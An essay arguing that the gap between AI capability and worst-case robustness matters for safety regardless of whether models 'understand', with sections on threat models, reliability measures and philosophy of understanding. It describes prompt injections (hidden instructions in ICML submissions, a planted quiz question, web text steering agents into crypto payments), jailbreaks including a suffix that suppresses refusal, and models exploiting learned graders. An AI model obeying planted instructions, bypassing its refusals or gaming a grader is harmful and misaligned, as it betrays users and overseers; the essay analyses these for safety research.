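# Why the gap between capability and robustness matters for AI safety, whatever understanding means

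## The argument and its terms

The capability–robustness gap is the difference between how good an AI system is on average and how reliable it is in the worst case an adversary can find. It matters to AI safety because a system may do expert work for months and then go badly wrong on one input built to fool it. The danger arguably depends on what the system can do and how well it holds up under attack. Once someone has measured both, the risk assessment doesn't change if they also conclude, as people often do after such a failure, that the system never "really understood" what it was doing.

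Examples of AI models doing expert work are easy to find. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

A model's failures can look silly beside its abilities. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML forbade some of its reviewers to use large language models (LLMs) and tested whether they complied. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any LLM that read the file to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. In trials beforehand, most of the models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organizers acknowledged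 that the check was easy to evade, but it still caught 795 reviews. A model that could summarize a research paper and criticize its method would also add two irrelevant phrases to its review because of an instruction hidden in the file.

Many people would take that as proof that the model never understood the paper. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), some participants at a workshop on GPT-3, an early LLM, saw robustness to adversarial examples (inputs that easily confuse a machine but not a person) as a mark of intelligence that models had yet to reach. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe brittleness as a key indicator that AI systems lack understanding. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce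 Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out that a drive-through worker would never empty the cash drawer because a customer slipped the request into an order, and they conclude that AI lacks the worker's grasp of context. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects that one failure proves the absence of understanding only if understanding is all or nothing, and in people it comes in degrees.

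### The terms

Capability is how well a system performs tasks under ordinary conditions. Researchers usually report it as an average over a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks, so a model that gets 90 of 100 algebra problems right scores 90%. Robustness is how well the system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A vision system lacks robustness if it mistakes a doctored stop sign for a speed limit sign. This well-known example appears in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference work on such attacks.

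A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the adversary wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. For example, the adversary might be a stranger who wants the user's password, can edit one web page, cannot see inside the model and gets 200 tries. Results for the same model can vary widely with these details. VentureBeat, drawing on the test results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. Safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitors that developers use to stop misuse, reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

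The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so three successes in 100 attempts is a rate of 3%. Testers also report the chance that at least one of several attempts works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time, and a hundred would do so more than 99% of the time. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some test situations and need many attempts in others. Testers therefore had to run the hundred attempts, because they could not have calculated the result from the one-attempt figure.

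A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a user who is refused dangerous instructions may get them by framing the request as a short story. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker does not need a new one for each request. Developers look for both through red-teaming, which means authorized attempts to break a system to measure or improve it.

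In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is normally the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) reads on the user's behalf, and the agent follows them. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" alone for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with a trusted prompt. Schneier and Raghavan also use the term for jailbreaks.

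Prompt injection can be undramatic. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that existed only in the PDF's invisible text layer. Both assistants noted that the sixth question was not on the page but still solved it correctly. They did not follow several other planted instructions, including one to identify themselves. Each assistant was run only once on each version of the quiz, so the test cannot establish a failure rate, but it shows that an assistant can follow some planted instructions and resist others in the same document.

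### Average, ordinary and worst-case reliability

A customer who asks an AI agent for a refund cares about ordinary reliability, meaning whether the agent will handle a slightly reworded request tomorrow the same way it handled the original today. Neither a benchmark average nor an attack test measures this, and it is often overlooked.

Let s(x) be a system's score on an input x, from 0 to 1. Average performance is the mean of s(x) over the inputs in a benchmark. Worst-case reliability is the minimum of s(x) over a stated set of inputs, those an adversary can reach under the threat model. Ordinary reliability concerns how much the outcome varies when the same task is repeated or changes in small, non-adversarial ways.

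Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a set of measures for ordinary reliability. For one of them, outcome consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds at each task half the time. If one agent solves 80 of 100 tasks every time and fails the other 20 every time, while another solves each task four times in five, both average 80%, but the first scores 1 on consistency and the second 0.36. If a user needs the second agent to get a task right five times in a row, it will do so about one time in three.

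The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. It ran each task five times, reworded each instruction five ways and deliberately introduced tool faults. Over those 24 months, reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks, while accuracy rose much more. Oddly, most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. The evidence is limited because the study used only two benchmarks and the newest generation of models came out too late to be included.

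Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks, and they use "robustness" to mean steadiness under accidental change. The steady agent could be perfectly consistent and still send refunds to a stranger every time it reads a certain sentence on a web page.

Worst-case reliability is also harder to measure than the other two. The set of possible inputs is usually far too large to search, so testers report the worst input they found, and the true worst case is at least that bad. An attack success rate of zero means only that testers found no input that caused a failure. These are reasons not to combine the three quantities. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate even in a single agent's test report, and setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

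### The argument in five steps

1. The harm a system can cause depends on what it can do and on how it fails.
2. Capability can rise without worst-case reliability keeping pace.
3. Deployed systems meet adversaries who search for their failures.
4. Risk forecasts therefore need a trend for robustness beside the trend for capability.
5. Once assessors have measured both, a verdict on whether the system "understands" adds nothing to the forecast.

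The opening premise is conceptual, close to the textbook idea of risk as likelihood times severity. It assumes a fixed setting, since the same model is more dangerous with access to a bank account than without. Refuting it would require a case where one of the two factors made no difference, such as a jailbreak that did as much damage on a model too weak to help as on a strong one. Anthropic reasons in line with the premise. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, and a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities.

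Whether robustness keeps pace with capability is an empirical question, and the word "can" in step 2 makes its claim modest. Newer models are sometimes more robust as well as more capable. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) discusses a benchmark comparison in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. The claim would fail if, under a fixed threat model, attack success fell in step with rising capability at every developer, without work aimed at the attacks.

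The claim about adversaries is empirical too. ICML's organizers used hidden prompts on their reviewers, but others use them for less respectable purposes. Some researchers have hidden prompts in their own papers to get favorable reports from AI tools, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). A statement from ICML 2025, reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), likened this to bribing a reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

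An optimizing adversary searches for an input that works by trying one, looking at the result and trying a better one. Planting a single line of text and hoping it works falls far short of such a search. A training process can also be an optimizing adversary. When developers train a model on scores from another model, called a learned grader, training favors whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. If valuable deployments drew only crude one-off attempts over a long period, that would be strong evidence against step 3.

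The call for a separate robustness trend follows only if capability does not closely predict robustness. If analysts could predict a model's attack success rate from its capability score with a small error, the capability trend would be enough, and step 4 would fail even though capability and robustness would still be different things. The Opus 5.5 results do not seem to follow a single trend. The model matches or beats Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's card and resists prompt injection about as well or better. But as an agent without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

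Step 5 is conceptual and the most contested, in the spirit of Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim. The technical name for the idea is screening off. Known facts screen off a further fact when learning it no longer changes the probability in question. A driver who can see that the road is wet learns nothing more about skidding from hearing that it rained. With C for measured capability, R for measured robustness and U for understanding, the claim is

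P(harm | C, R, U) = P(harm | C, R).

How well this argument holds up depends on what U means. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) separates two meanings that people in the debate conflate, passing ever harder tests and being conscious. If understanding is test performance, C and R already include it. If it is consciousness, then a philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no inner experience, would do as much harm as that person.

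In a third sense, understanding is some inner mechanism, such as a causal model of the world, that makes good behavior carry over to new situations. This sense gives the argument more trouble. Mitchell and Krakauer hold that machine understanding matters for how far people can trust machines to drive cars or diagnose diseases. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that people attribute understanding to one another because doing so helps them predict behavior. These objections have force because testing is always finite, and someone who knew the mechanism might foresee a failure that no tester had yet found. Even *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which defines understanding by an agent's answers, concedes that nobody can ask every question in scope.

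Mitchell and Krakauer give an example of how such a hunch gets settled. BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test of reasoning about arguments. One research group found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answers, and when researchers rewrote the test to remove those clues, BERT did little better than random guessing. Doubts about understanding may well help testers decide where to look, but it was the second score that changed the estimate of BERT's reliability. Step 5 is therefore safe only where the measurement is thorough. It would be false if two systems with the same measured capability and robustness failed differently, in the way that an independent test of understanding had predicted.

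### Two inferences to give up

Anyone who accepts the five steps has to drop the inference "it does not understand, so it is not dangerous". An agent can be tricked into sending money to the wrong account whether or not it understands anything. A related argument is sound, that a system cannot do harm by doing something it is unable to do, but its premise is about capability, which tests can check.

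Some people who worry about AI have made the opposite inference, that a very capable system must also be robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI's early statement of the gap, describes a common assumption in the safety community that systems would naturally become robust as they improved. Go programs far stronger than any human have since become the standard counterexample, because they lose to opponents trained to beat them.

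Theory can show that good average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance. Measuring how large the gap is in practice, and whether it is closing, requires controlled experiments and comparisons of released models under the same attacks. Incident records show whether real adversaries attack, but they omit whatever nobody noticed or reported. Forecasts have to combine all these kinds of evidence, so they have the weaknesses of each.

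## Is machine understanding a question about facts or about a word?

The view that the question is idle goes back to the early days of computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He noted that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll would be the way to find it, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

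Turing thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He expected that by the end of the twentieth century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could talk of machines thinking without being contradicted. Yet he admitted that he could not drop the question entirely, because people would disagree about whether the imitation game was a proper substitute, and they still do. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided.

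Dijkstra (1984) made the remark about swimming submarines in *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address at a regional computing conference in Austin, Texas, in November 1984. He mentioned submarines only once, while complaining that Turing and John von Neumann had confused the young field by talking about thinking machines and brains. This is a little unfair to Turing, who had called the question of whether machines can think meaningless 34 years earlier. Much of the lecture is about how hard it is to write reliable programs. Dijkstra told the audience that he had been reading about the Space Shuttle's on-board software and would not ride in the Shuttle, a judgment that evidently didn't depend on whether the software could think.

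People who disagree about whether submarines swim still agree about how fast and how deep submarines go. Dijkstra's comparison with machines works only if people who disagree about whether machines understand also agree on all the other facts about the machines, and he did not show that they do.

### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to check whether a dispute is about facts or about a word. He begins with a story from William James about a squirrel that clings to a tree and keeps the trunk between itself and a man walking around the tree. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

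Chalmers's method doesn't require a definition of the disputed word, which is often hard to give. The two sides stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where agreeing on it would settle the original dispute. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about facts; otherwise it was probably about the word. For example, two people arguing over whether a suspect is a murderer can give up that word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. An argument over whether Pluto is a planet may well end once the word "planet" is dropped, because both sides agree about Pluto itself.

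Suppose two analysts, Ruth and Omar, are assessing a medical model. They agree that it scores 95% on a diagnosis benchmark and that a red team failed in all 50 attempts to make it recommend a dangerous dose. They also agree about every other test result, but Ruth says the model understands medicine and Omar says it doesn't. Now suppose they have to continue the discussion without using "understand", "grasp", "comprehend" or "really know".

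Ruth and Omar may find they have nothing left to disagree about. Perhaps Ruth meant that the system can do the job, and Omar meant that it has no internal model of how the body works. Both can be right under the framework described in *Understanding Large Language Models*, because a machine may qualify on accounts of understanding based on ability and fail on accounts based on internal representations. Chalmers would have them write "understanding₁" for the ability and "understanding₂" for the internal model. If they agree that the system has understanding₁ and lacks understanding₂, their disagreement was about the word "understanding".

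The same is true if Omar only meant that the model has never seen or touched a patient. Skeptics often make this point. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word only with other Chinese words. Ruth can accept all of this, since she never thought the model had touched a patient.

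But Omar may say that the model will make mistakes on rare diseases that the benchmark left out, while Ruth expects it to handle them. Even if they agree on every benchmark result, this is a disagreement about facts, and they can settle it by testing the model on those diseases.

Omar might also mean that the model has no experiences at all. Chalmers allows that some terms may be so basic that people who agree not to use them have no other words to state their dispute. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and "conscious" may be one of those terms. If so, Ruth and Omar could have a real disagreement that no test of behavior would settle.

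Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what they already agree on. So some people who disagree about machine understanding are disagreeing about a word, while others are disagreeing about facts. Of Ruth and Omar's possible disagreements, only the one about rare diseases bears on whether a patient comes to harm.

### What the equation assumes

With C for capability, R for robustness and U for understanding, the claim that the question is idle was

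P(harm | C, R, U) = P(harm | C, R).

This is compatible with understanding being very informative to someone who has measured nothing. A hospital that knew only that one model understood medicine and another did not should certainly choose the one that did. The equation concerns what happens after the measurements are in. Bayes' rule gives another way to read it:

P(harm | C, R, U) / P(harm | C, R) = P(U | C, R, harm) / P(U | C, R).

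Among systems with the same capability and robustness, some later cause harm. If understanding is as common among those systems as in the whole group, the right-hand side is 1 and understanding is screened off. If understanding is less common among the harmful systems than among the rest, the equation is false.

It also requires that the systems have the same users, the same access to tools and the same adversaries, and that "understanding" keep one meaning throughout. The equation as written has no term for ordinary reliability, so an assessor would have to measure that too and include it in what is known.

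The most demanding assumption is that C and R are the system's real properties, when assessors only ever have test results. Write T for those results, and r for a possible true level of robustness. If capability is known and the equation holds for the true values, then

P(harm | T, U) = Σ P(harm | r) × P(r | T, U),

where the sum runs over the possible levels. Understanding now appears in one place only, the estimate of how robust the system is. It can change the forecast if the tests leave that estimate open.

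Suppose that before the red team began, Ruth and Omar both thought the attack success rate must be either 1% or 5%. Ruth, who believes the model understands medicine, gave the 1% rate a probability of 80%. Omar gave it 20%. If attempts are independent, the probability that 50 attacks all fail is about 61% at the 1% rate and 8% at the 5% rate. After seeing 50 failed attacks, Ruth should be 97% confident in the 1% rate and Omar 66%. After 200, both should be more than 99.8% confident, and their views on understanding would hardly affect their estimates.

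The example makes testing look easier than it is because it treats all attacks as alike. Ruth and Omar may still disagree about an untried kind of attack almost as much as they did at the start. The benchmark score won't help them predict the result unless capability predicts robustness well, and we would have to compare released models to find out whether it does. An opinion about machine understanding might still be useful in such cases.

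### The case that understanding predicts failure

Mitchell and Krakauer attribute brittleness to shortcut learning, in which a system relies on accidental correlations in its data. BERT's reliance on words such as "not" was one example, and they think standard benchmarks probably contain many more shortcuts that nobody has found. They suggest that, for the largest models, every test may contain correlations complex enough to allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, has also argued that systems that learn correlations without the underlying concepts tend to fail when conditions change.

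Researchers can sometimes see such a shortcut inside a model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a version of GPT-2 that researchers had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. It did so reliably, but the researchers found that, inside the model, actors' names were steering the verdict before the model had fully processed the review. When they replaced a name with one associated with the opposite sentiment in the training data, the verdict often flipped.

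Queloz and Beckmann use cases like this in what is probably the strongest recent argument that the question of understanding is "anything but idle". They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She can't decide whether to trust it from a 95% benchmark score, because a model can earn that score with shortcuts. More benchmarks help, but this patient is unusual. She could look at the model's record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She needs to know about something inside the model that persists from case to case. If she asks whether the model tracks causes, copes with new cases or gives answers that fit together, she is asking about what philosophers have always meant by understanding. On their view, anyone who avoids the word will reintroduce the concept "in all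 but name".

The argument succeeds against people who think that good outputs are enough, however a model produced them. Queloz and Beckmann call them indifferentists and remark that they practice the view more often than they defend it in print. The argument is less damaging to the equation, because the tests that Queloz and Beckmann recommend to people who cannot inspect a model's internals are all tests of behavior. They suggest trying the model on difficult new cases, changing details that should make no difference, and changing details that should. If the doctor's model gives the same diagnosis after she reorders the symptoms and a different one after she changes a crucial blood result, she has learned something useful, and Omar can accept it without giving up his view of understanding. Dijkstra could also have accepted the concession "in all but name", since he thought the name was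 irrelevant.

A doubt about understanding therefore works as a prediction, and, as with BERT, test results should replace it once they are available. If Omar predicts trouble with rare diseases and the model handles a large and varied set of them, he can't keep calling it dangerous with rare diseases on the grounds that it "still doesn't understand". If the model fails, Ruth's belief that it understands medicine doesn't make it any safer for patients.

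*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) suggests that the concept of understanding developed as a proxy for robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably across varied situations. Such competence takes a lot of work to observe. A patient cannot watch a surgeon perform 500 operations, but can ask a few questions and see whether the answers make sense. Philipp Koralus, whom the paper cites, would skip the proxy and ask about competence directly. Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence is only ever partly visible and that brittle competence is easily mistaken for robust competence.

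That reply is fair, but the proxy comes from long experience with people and can mislead when applied to a language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* recounts an experiment in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It also correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme, so only asking it questions about rhyme would not have revealed the failure.

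The philosopher Daniel Dennett feared mistakes of this kind on a larger scale, with people overestimating how much their machines comprehend and giving them authority far beyond their competence. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the habit behind such mistakes, the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users believed it understood them. Dennett's worry is consistent with the equation, which assumes a fixed setting, because it concerns how people choose that setting. A hospital that believes its model understands medicine may let it prescribe without a doctor's signature, which raises the risk even though the model is the same. The remedy is to base the signature requirement on the model's measured reliability. But beliefs about understanding can cause harm whether or not they are true, and a forecaster who ignores them may misjudge how people will use a system.

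### Looking for understanding inside a model

Understanding would be a more useful idea if researchers could find it directly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that researchers have begun to do so. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a trained network, and distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it forms one internal representation for the many ways a thing can appear, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and pictures. State-of-the-world understanding requires it to connect such representations into facts and keep track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that replaces a mass of memorized cases.

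Their best example of tracking changes is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. It was never shown a board or the rules. Its trainers held back every game that began with a particular move, about a quarter of the possible games, and it still produced legal moves in those. Researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The best of the early probes had an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the internal record of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was evidently using the record to choose its moves.

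Beckmann and Queloz also report that the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board in the last moves of a game. With few squares left, a simpler rule of thumb may have required less computation. A tester who knew this would check the endgame first, even without having seen the model fail.

In the 2026 paper on polyphony, the same two philosophers define understanding for models in terms of "sound circuitry", meaning internal mechanisms that match the relevant structure of a subject well enough to give reliable answers. They distinguish the depth of understanding, which is how accurate and general the mechanisms are, from its hold, which is how reliably the mechanisms are applied correctly and determine the output. The rhyming case might combine fair depth with poor hold, though nobody can tell from the behavior alone.

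A failure therefore does not prove that a model lacked understanding. One group trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, found that its errors implied impossible streets, and concluded that it was very far from having recovered the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later extracted an accurate map from the model's activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism for locating the taxi on that map, which became unreliable on detours and on journeys longer than those in training. This diagnosis does not make the model's routes any more reliable, but it shows engineers what to repair. In another case, language models were failing to balance parentheses, and strengthening their reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

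Depth and hold are closely related to capability and robustness, but are studied by looking inside the model. Queloz and Beckmann say that any claim of understanding must state the range of cases it covers. If that range includes anything an attacker can send, a claim of firm hold is almost a claim of worst-case reliability. Mechanistic evidence therefore usefully adds to the test results T, but it has gaps. The graphs that researchers draw of a model's computation are approximate, and each graph covers a single answer. Models also often have several mechanisms for the same task, so finding that a known good one was inactive doesn't show that the answer came from a bad one.

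Such evidence may be better than any attack test for forecasting. The equation describes a given system at a given time, but forecasters also want to know about systems that nobody has built yet, and those have no test results. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a model with no sound mechanism for a task needs deeper training, while one that has the mechanism but fails to use it may need only adjustments after training, which take fewer resources. If that is right, two models with the same attack success rate today could have quite different prospects of improvement. Analysts could base their forecast on a diagnosis of the mechanism, and they could agree on that diagnosis while disagreeing about whether to call the mechanism understanding.

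### Searle on machines without malice

John Searle, a philosopher best known for arguing that a program could hold a conversation in Chinese without understanding any, reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books* in 2014. He argued that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves is not a real danger, because computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, a malicious machine would need real malice, which requires consciousness, and computers are not conscious.

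Even if every premise is true, the argument rules out only malice. Searle granted that a computer may fly airplanes and drive cars without being conscious, so an unconscious machine can also crash them. He also found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behavior.

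Bostrom had anticipated the objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) cites a footnote in which he declines to assume that a superintelligent machine would have "true intentionality" and says the matter seems irrelevant to his concerns. The article also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sees the problem as a machine making very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Its own example is the faulty trading software that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, although nobody supposes the software intended harm.

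Chalmers's method also works on Searle's vocabulary. Without using the words "motive", "want" or "malice", we can ask whether a system given some task would disable anything likely to interrupt it. That question is about what the system does, and philosophers can try to answer it whether or not they think the system has desires. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends reserving words such as "belief" and "desire" for carefully specified functional roles. Defined that way, the words can help with prediction without claiming anything about inner life.

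Searle has a good reply to people who expect machines to rebel because intelligence brings pride and resentment. Their fear depends on whether machines can have anything like those feelings, and there is little reason to assume they can. MIRI dismisses the same fear as a Hollywood story. Poundstone (2015), in *Can Submarines Swim?*, is less sure it can be dismissed. He starts from Dijkstra's remark and ends by taking misbehaving machines seriously, partly because some people will want to build machines with a will of their own, whether or not there is a practical reason to.

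### The hope that a machine will know what we mean

Russell compares a machine with a badly specified goal to the genie in the lamp, who gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It is natural to hope that this problem will go away as machines improve, because a system that really grasped our intentions would surely not ruin us through a misunderstanding.

An agent with a good idea of what its user wants is better able to recognize that a line on a web page asking for the user's password isn't part of the job. But knowing what people want is a capability, and con artists have it too. For a system to be safe, that knowledge must keep guiding what it does under pressure from an attacker, a scoring rule that rewards the wrong answer, or an instruction to finish no matter what.

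GPT-4o's rhyme shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to act on it even when no one is trying to make it fail. An attacker can also cause such a failure with a jailbreak. Queloz and Beckmann cite research in which a suffix added to a dangerous request suppressed an internal feature that would ordinarily have triggered a refusal. The model still had the refusal mechanism, but the attack kept it from operating.

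The hope is best treated as a prediction that models which are better at inferring intentions will also be harder to turn against the people they serve. It may hold for only some attacks. To find out, testers need to measure how well a model infers intentions and, separately, how well the same model resists attacks.

### People can be fooled too

A successful attack on an AI system doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding, even though such attacks often look so absurd that nothing else seems to explain them. People can be fooled too. Fraudsters regularly deceive doctors about investments and accountants about payments, yet nobody concludes that the accountants don't understand money. Users who thought the chatbot Eliza understood them were wrong about a very simple program, but they understood their own side of the conversation.

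Even adversarial images, a well-known weakness of machine vision, can affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to mislead computer vision models, then showed them to people for a fraction of a second. The alterations made people more likely to make the same mistakes. People are much harder to fool this way when they have time to look properly, so the result does not show that humans and machines are equally vulnerable to such images.

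If being exploitable proved a lack of understanding, then, nobody would understand anything. A defender of the inference can reply that the difference is one of degree, because machines fail more often, on sillier inputs, or in ways that no competent person would. This is often true, as the example of the drive-through worker suggests. But such a comparison is about robustness under a threat model: how often people and machines fail, on which inputs, and after how much effort by the attacker.

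Machines also face a different threat model from people, which makes them look worse and also makes them more dangerous. A swindler gets a few tries at each victim, who may become suspicious or call the police. Someone attacking a language model can often start over thousands of times against an identical copy, and an attack that works on one copy will usually work on the others. If a swindler could reset an accountant's memory after every failed attempt, the accountant would probably lose the money in the end too.

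### Where the question still matters

All this concerns forecasts of harm to people. Whether a machine has a mind can matter a great deal for other purposes. MIRI gives the example of bears. Hikers can predict what a hungry bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, and finding out probably wouldn't change the safety advice. But the answer would affect how people ought to treat bears. Similarly, if an AI system can suffer, its welfare matters, and measuring its attack success rate cannot show whether it can suffer.

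Responsibility is another case. Chalmers points out that some disputes over words have serious consequences, because laws and contracts depend on what counts as murder or marriage. Courts commonly treat a person who knew what they were doing differently from one who did not. If an AI agent sends a client's savings to a thief, someone has to decide whether the agent could bear any of the blame or whether all of it falls on the people who built, sold and deployed it. The loss is the same either way, but the answer may affect whom the client sues.

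Mitchell and Krakauer think that large models may have a new, nonhuman form of understanding, suited to problems that require enormous amounts of stored knowledge, while human understanding works from little data and a clear sense of causes. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that deep learning systems often achieve systematic understanding of their subjects, but that this understanding is fragmented and rarely completely general. These are claims about how the systems work, and scientists can find them worth investigating even when the answer would not change any decision about whether a particular model is safe to use.

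## Theory: why good average performance does not bound the worst case

A classifier can get 99.87% of ordinary inputs right but get 99.87% of them wrong once an adversary has altered each one slightly. Building such a classifier on paper takes only basic statistics. A high benchmark score therefore puts no limit on how badly a system can do under attack.

### Average loss and adversarial loss

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out a widely used way to compare the two situations. Let x be an input, y the correct answer, and θ the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L is a penalty for bad answers. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

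average loss = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E means the average over inputs as they naturally occur. Now suppose an adversary can add a change δ to each input, picking the most harmful one from a set S of allowed changes:

adversarial loss = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A developer who wants a robust model looks for the θ that minimizes this second quantity. Researchers call this a min-max problem, because the developer minimizes what the adversary maximizes. The set S is the part of the threat model that defines which changes the adversary can make. For images, it often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than some small amount.

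If the adversary can leave an input unchanged, the adversarial loss is at least as large as the average loss. A model with almost no adversarial loss therefore also does well on ordinary inputs, and Mądry and colleagues stress that it is safe from every attack in S, including ones nobody has invented yet. But a low average loss doesn't guarantee a low adversarial loss, because the average loss depends only on inputs that occur naturally, and x + δ may be an input that never would occur naturally.

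Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats and dogs using 10,000 measurements. Each measurement is almost useless by itself, because it averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with random noise whose standard deviation is 1. The classifier takes the mean of all 10,000 and outputs "cat" if the result is positive. Averaging shrinks the noise's standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the signal of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, and the classifier is wrong about 0.13% of the time.

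An adversary now shifts every measurement by 0.06 toward the wrong animal. The mean for a cat drops from +0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier's error rate rises from 0.13% (the average loss) to 99.87% (the adversarial loss). Each shift is about a sixteenth of the measurement's normal noise, but the shifts all push the same way, so they add up across 10,000 measurements while the random errors mostly cancel out.

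The adversarial loss still covers only ordinary inputs and limited changes to them. Someone attacking a chatbot can usually type anything, so they may need only one input that makes it fail, however unusual that input is.

### Many tries at a small chance

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of N tries succeeds is

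1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.005, the system resists 99.5% of attempts. An attacker still succeeds at least once in 100 tries about 39% of the time, and in 1,000 tries 99.3% of the time. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 139th try. To keep the risk from 1,000 tries to 1%, the developer would have to cut p by a factor of 500, to about 0.00001.

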